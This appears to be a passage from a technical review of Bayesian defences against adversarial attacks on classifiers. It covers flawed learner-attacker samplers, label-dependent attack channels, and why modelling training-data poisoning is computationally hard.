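A learner and an attacker with opposite aims don't fit easily into one probability model. In 2018, Ye and Zhu proposed a sampler that alternates between drawing parameters that give a low loss on the altered data and drawing altered data that give a high loss under those parameters. Arce and colleagues prove that no joint distribution is consistent with both steps, because the loss would have to enter it with a minus sign for the learner and a plus sign for the attacker. The sampler therefore has no valid posterior to converge to.

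Their own framework avoids this contradiction, but its channel formally depends on the input and the parameters, not on the true label. Real attackers often use the label, as when a spammer alters spam and leaves legitimate mail alone. If the designer in the "prize" example used a channel that added "meeting" to 70% of all messages with "prize" alone, spam or not, the probability of spam for a message with both words would be 0.89 instead of 0.93.

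The simulated attacks in training also use the label, which the learned attacker takes as an input. Suppose a model gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and an attacker can lower the probability of whichever class is correct by 0.1. The averaged likelihoods of the two labels are then 0.5 and 0.3, which don't add up to 1. The result is therefore not strictly a likelihood, though it can still be a useful training score, like the divergence-based scores in robust posteriors.

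### Why poisoning is harder to model

All of these defences assume clean training data. Rios Insua and colleagues write down an equivalent defence against poisoning, in which the defender averages over the attacks that could have produced the observed training set, but they don't work it out for any example. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues leave poisoning to future work.

The main obstacle is the number of possible attacks. A defender who suspects that someone altered the records of 20 of the 16,560 businesses in the microcredit trial has about $10^{66}$ possible sets of altered records to consider, each with many possible original values and its own posterior. If the attacker deleted records, the defender has to consider what the missing records might have contained.

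Simulating an attacker with a target posterior also takes much longer than simulating a spammer. The defender compares only a few dozen possible changes to a spam message, whereas a target posterior would require a distribution over targets and a full poisoning attack for each one drawn. Carreau and colleagues' 60-change coordinate search on house prices took 156 seconds, so 1,000 simulated attacks of that length would take about 43 hours.

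Poisoning could even weaken the defences against altered inputs. The reactive defence takes its candidates for the clean input from the training set, so an attacker who can add training records can add candidates that favour the wrong answer.
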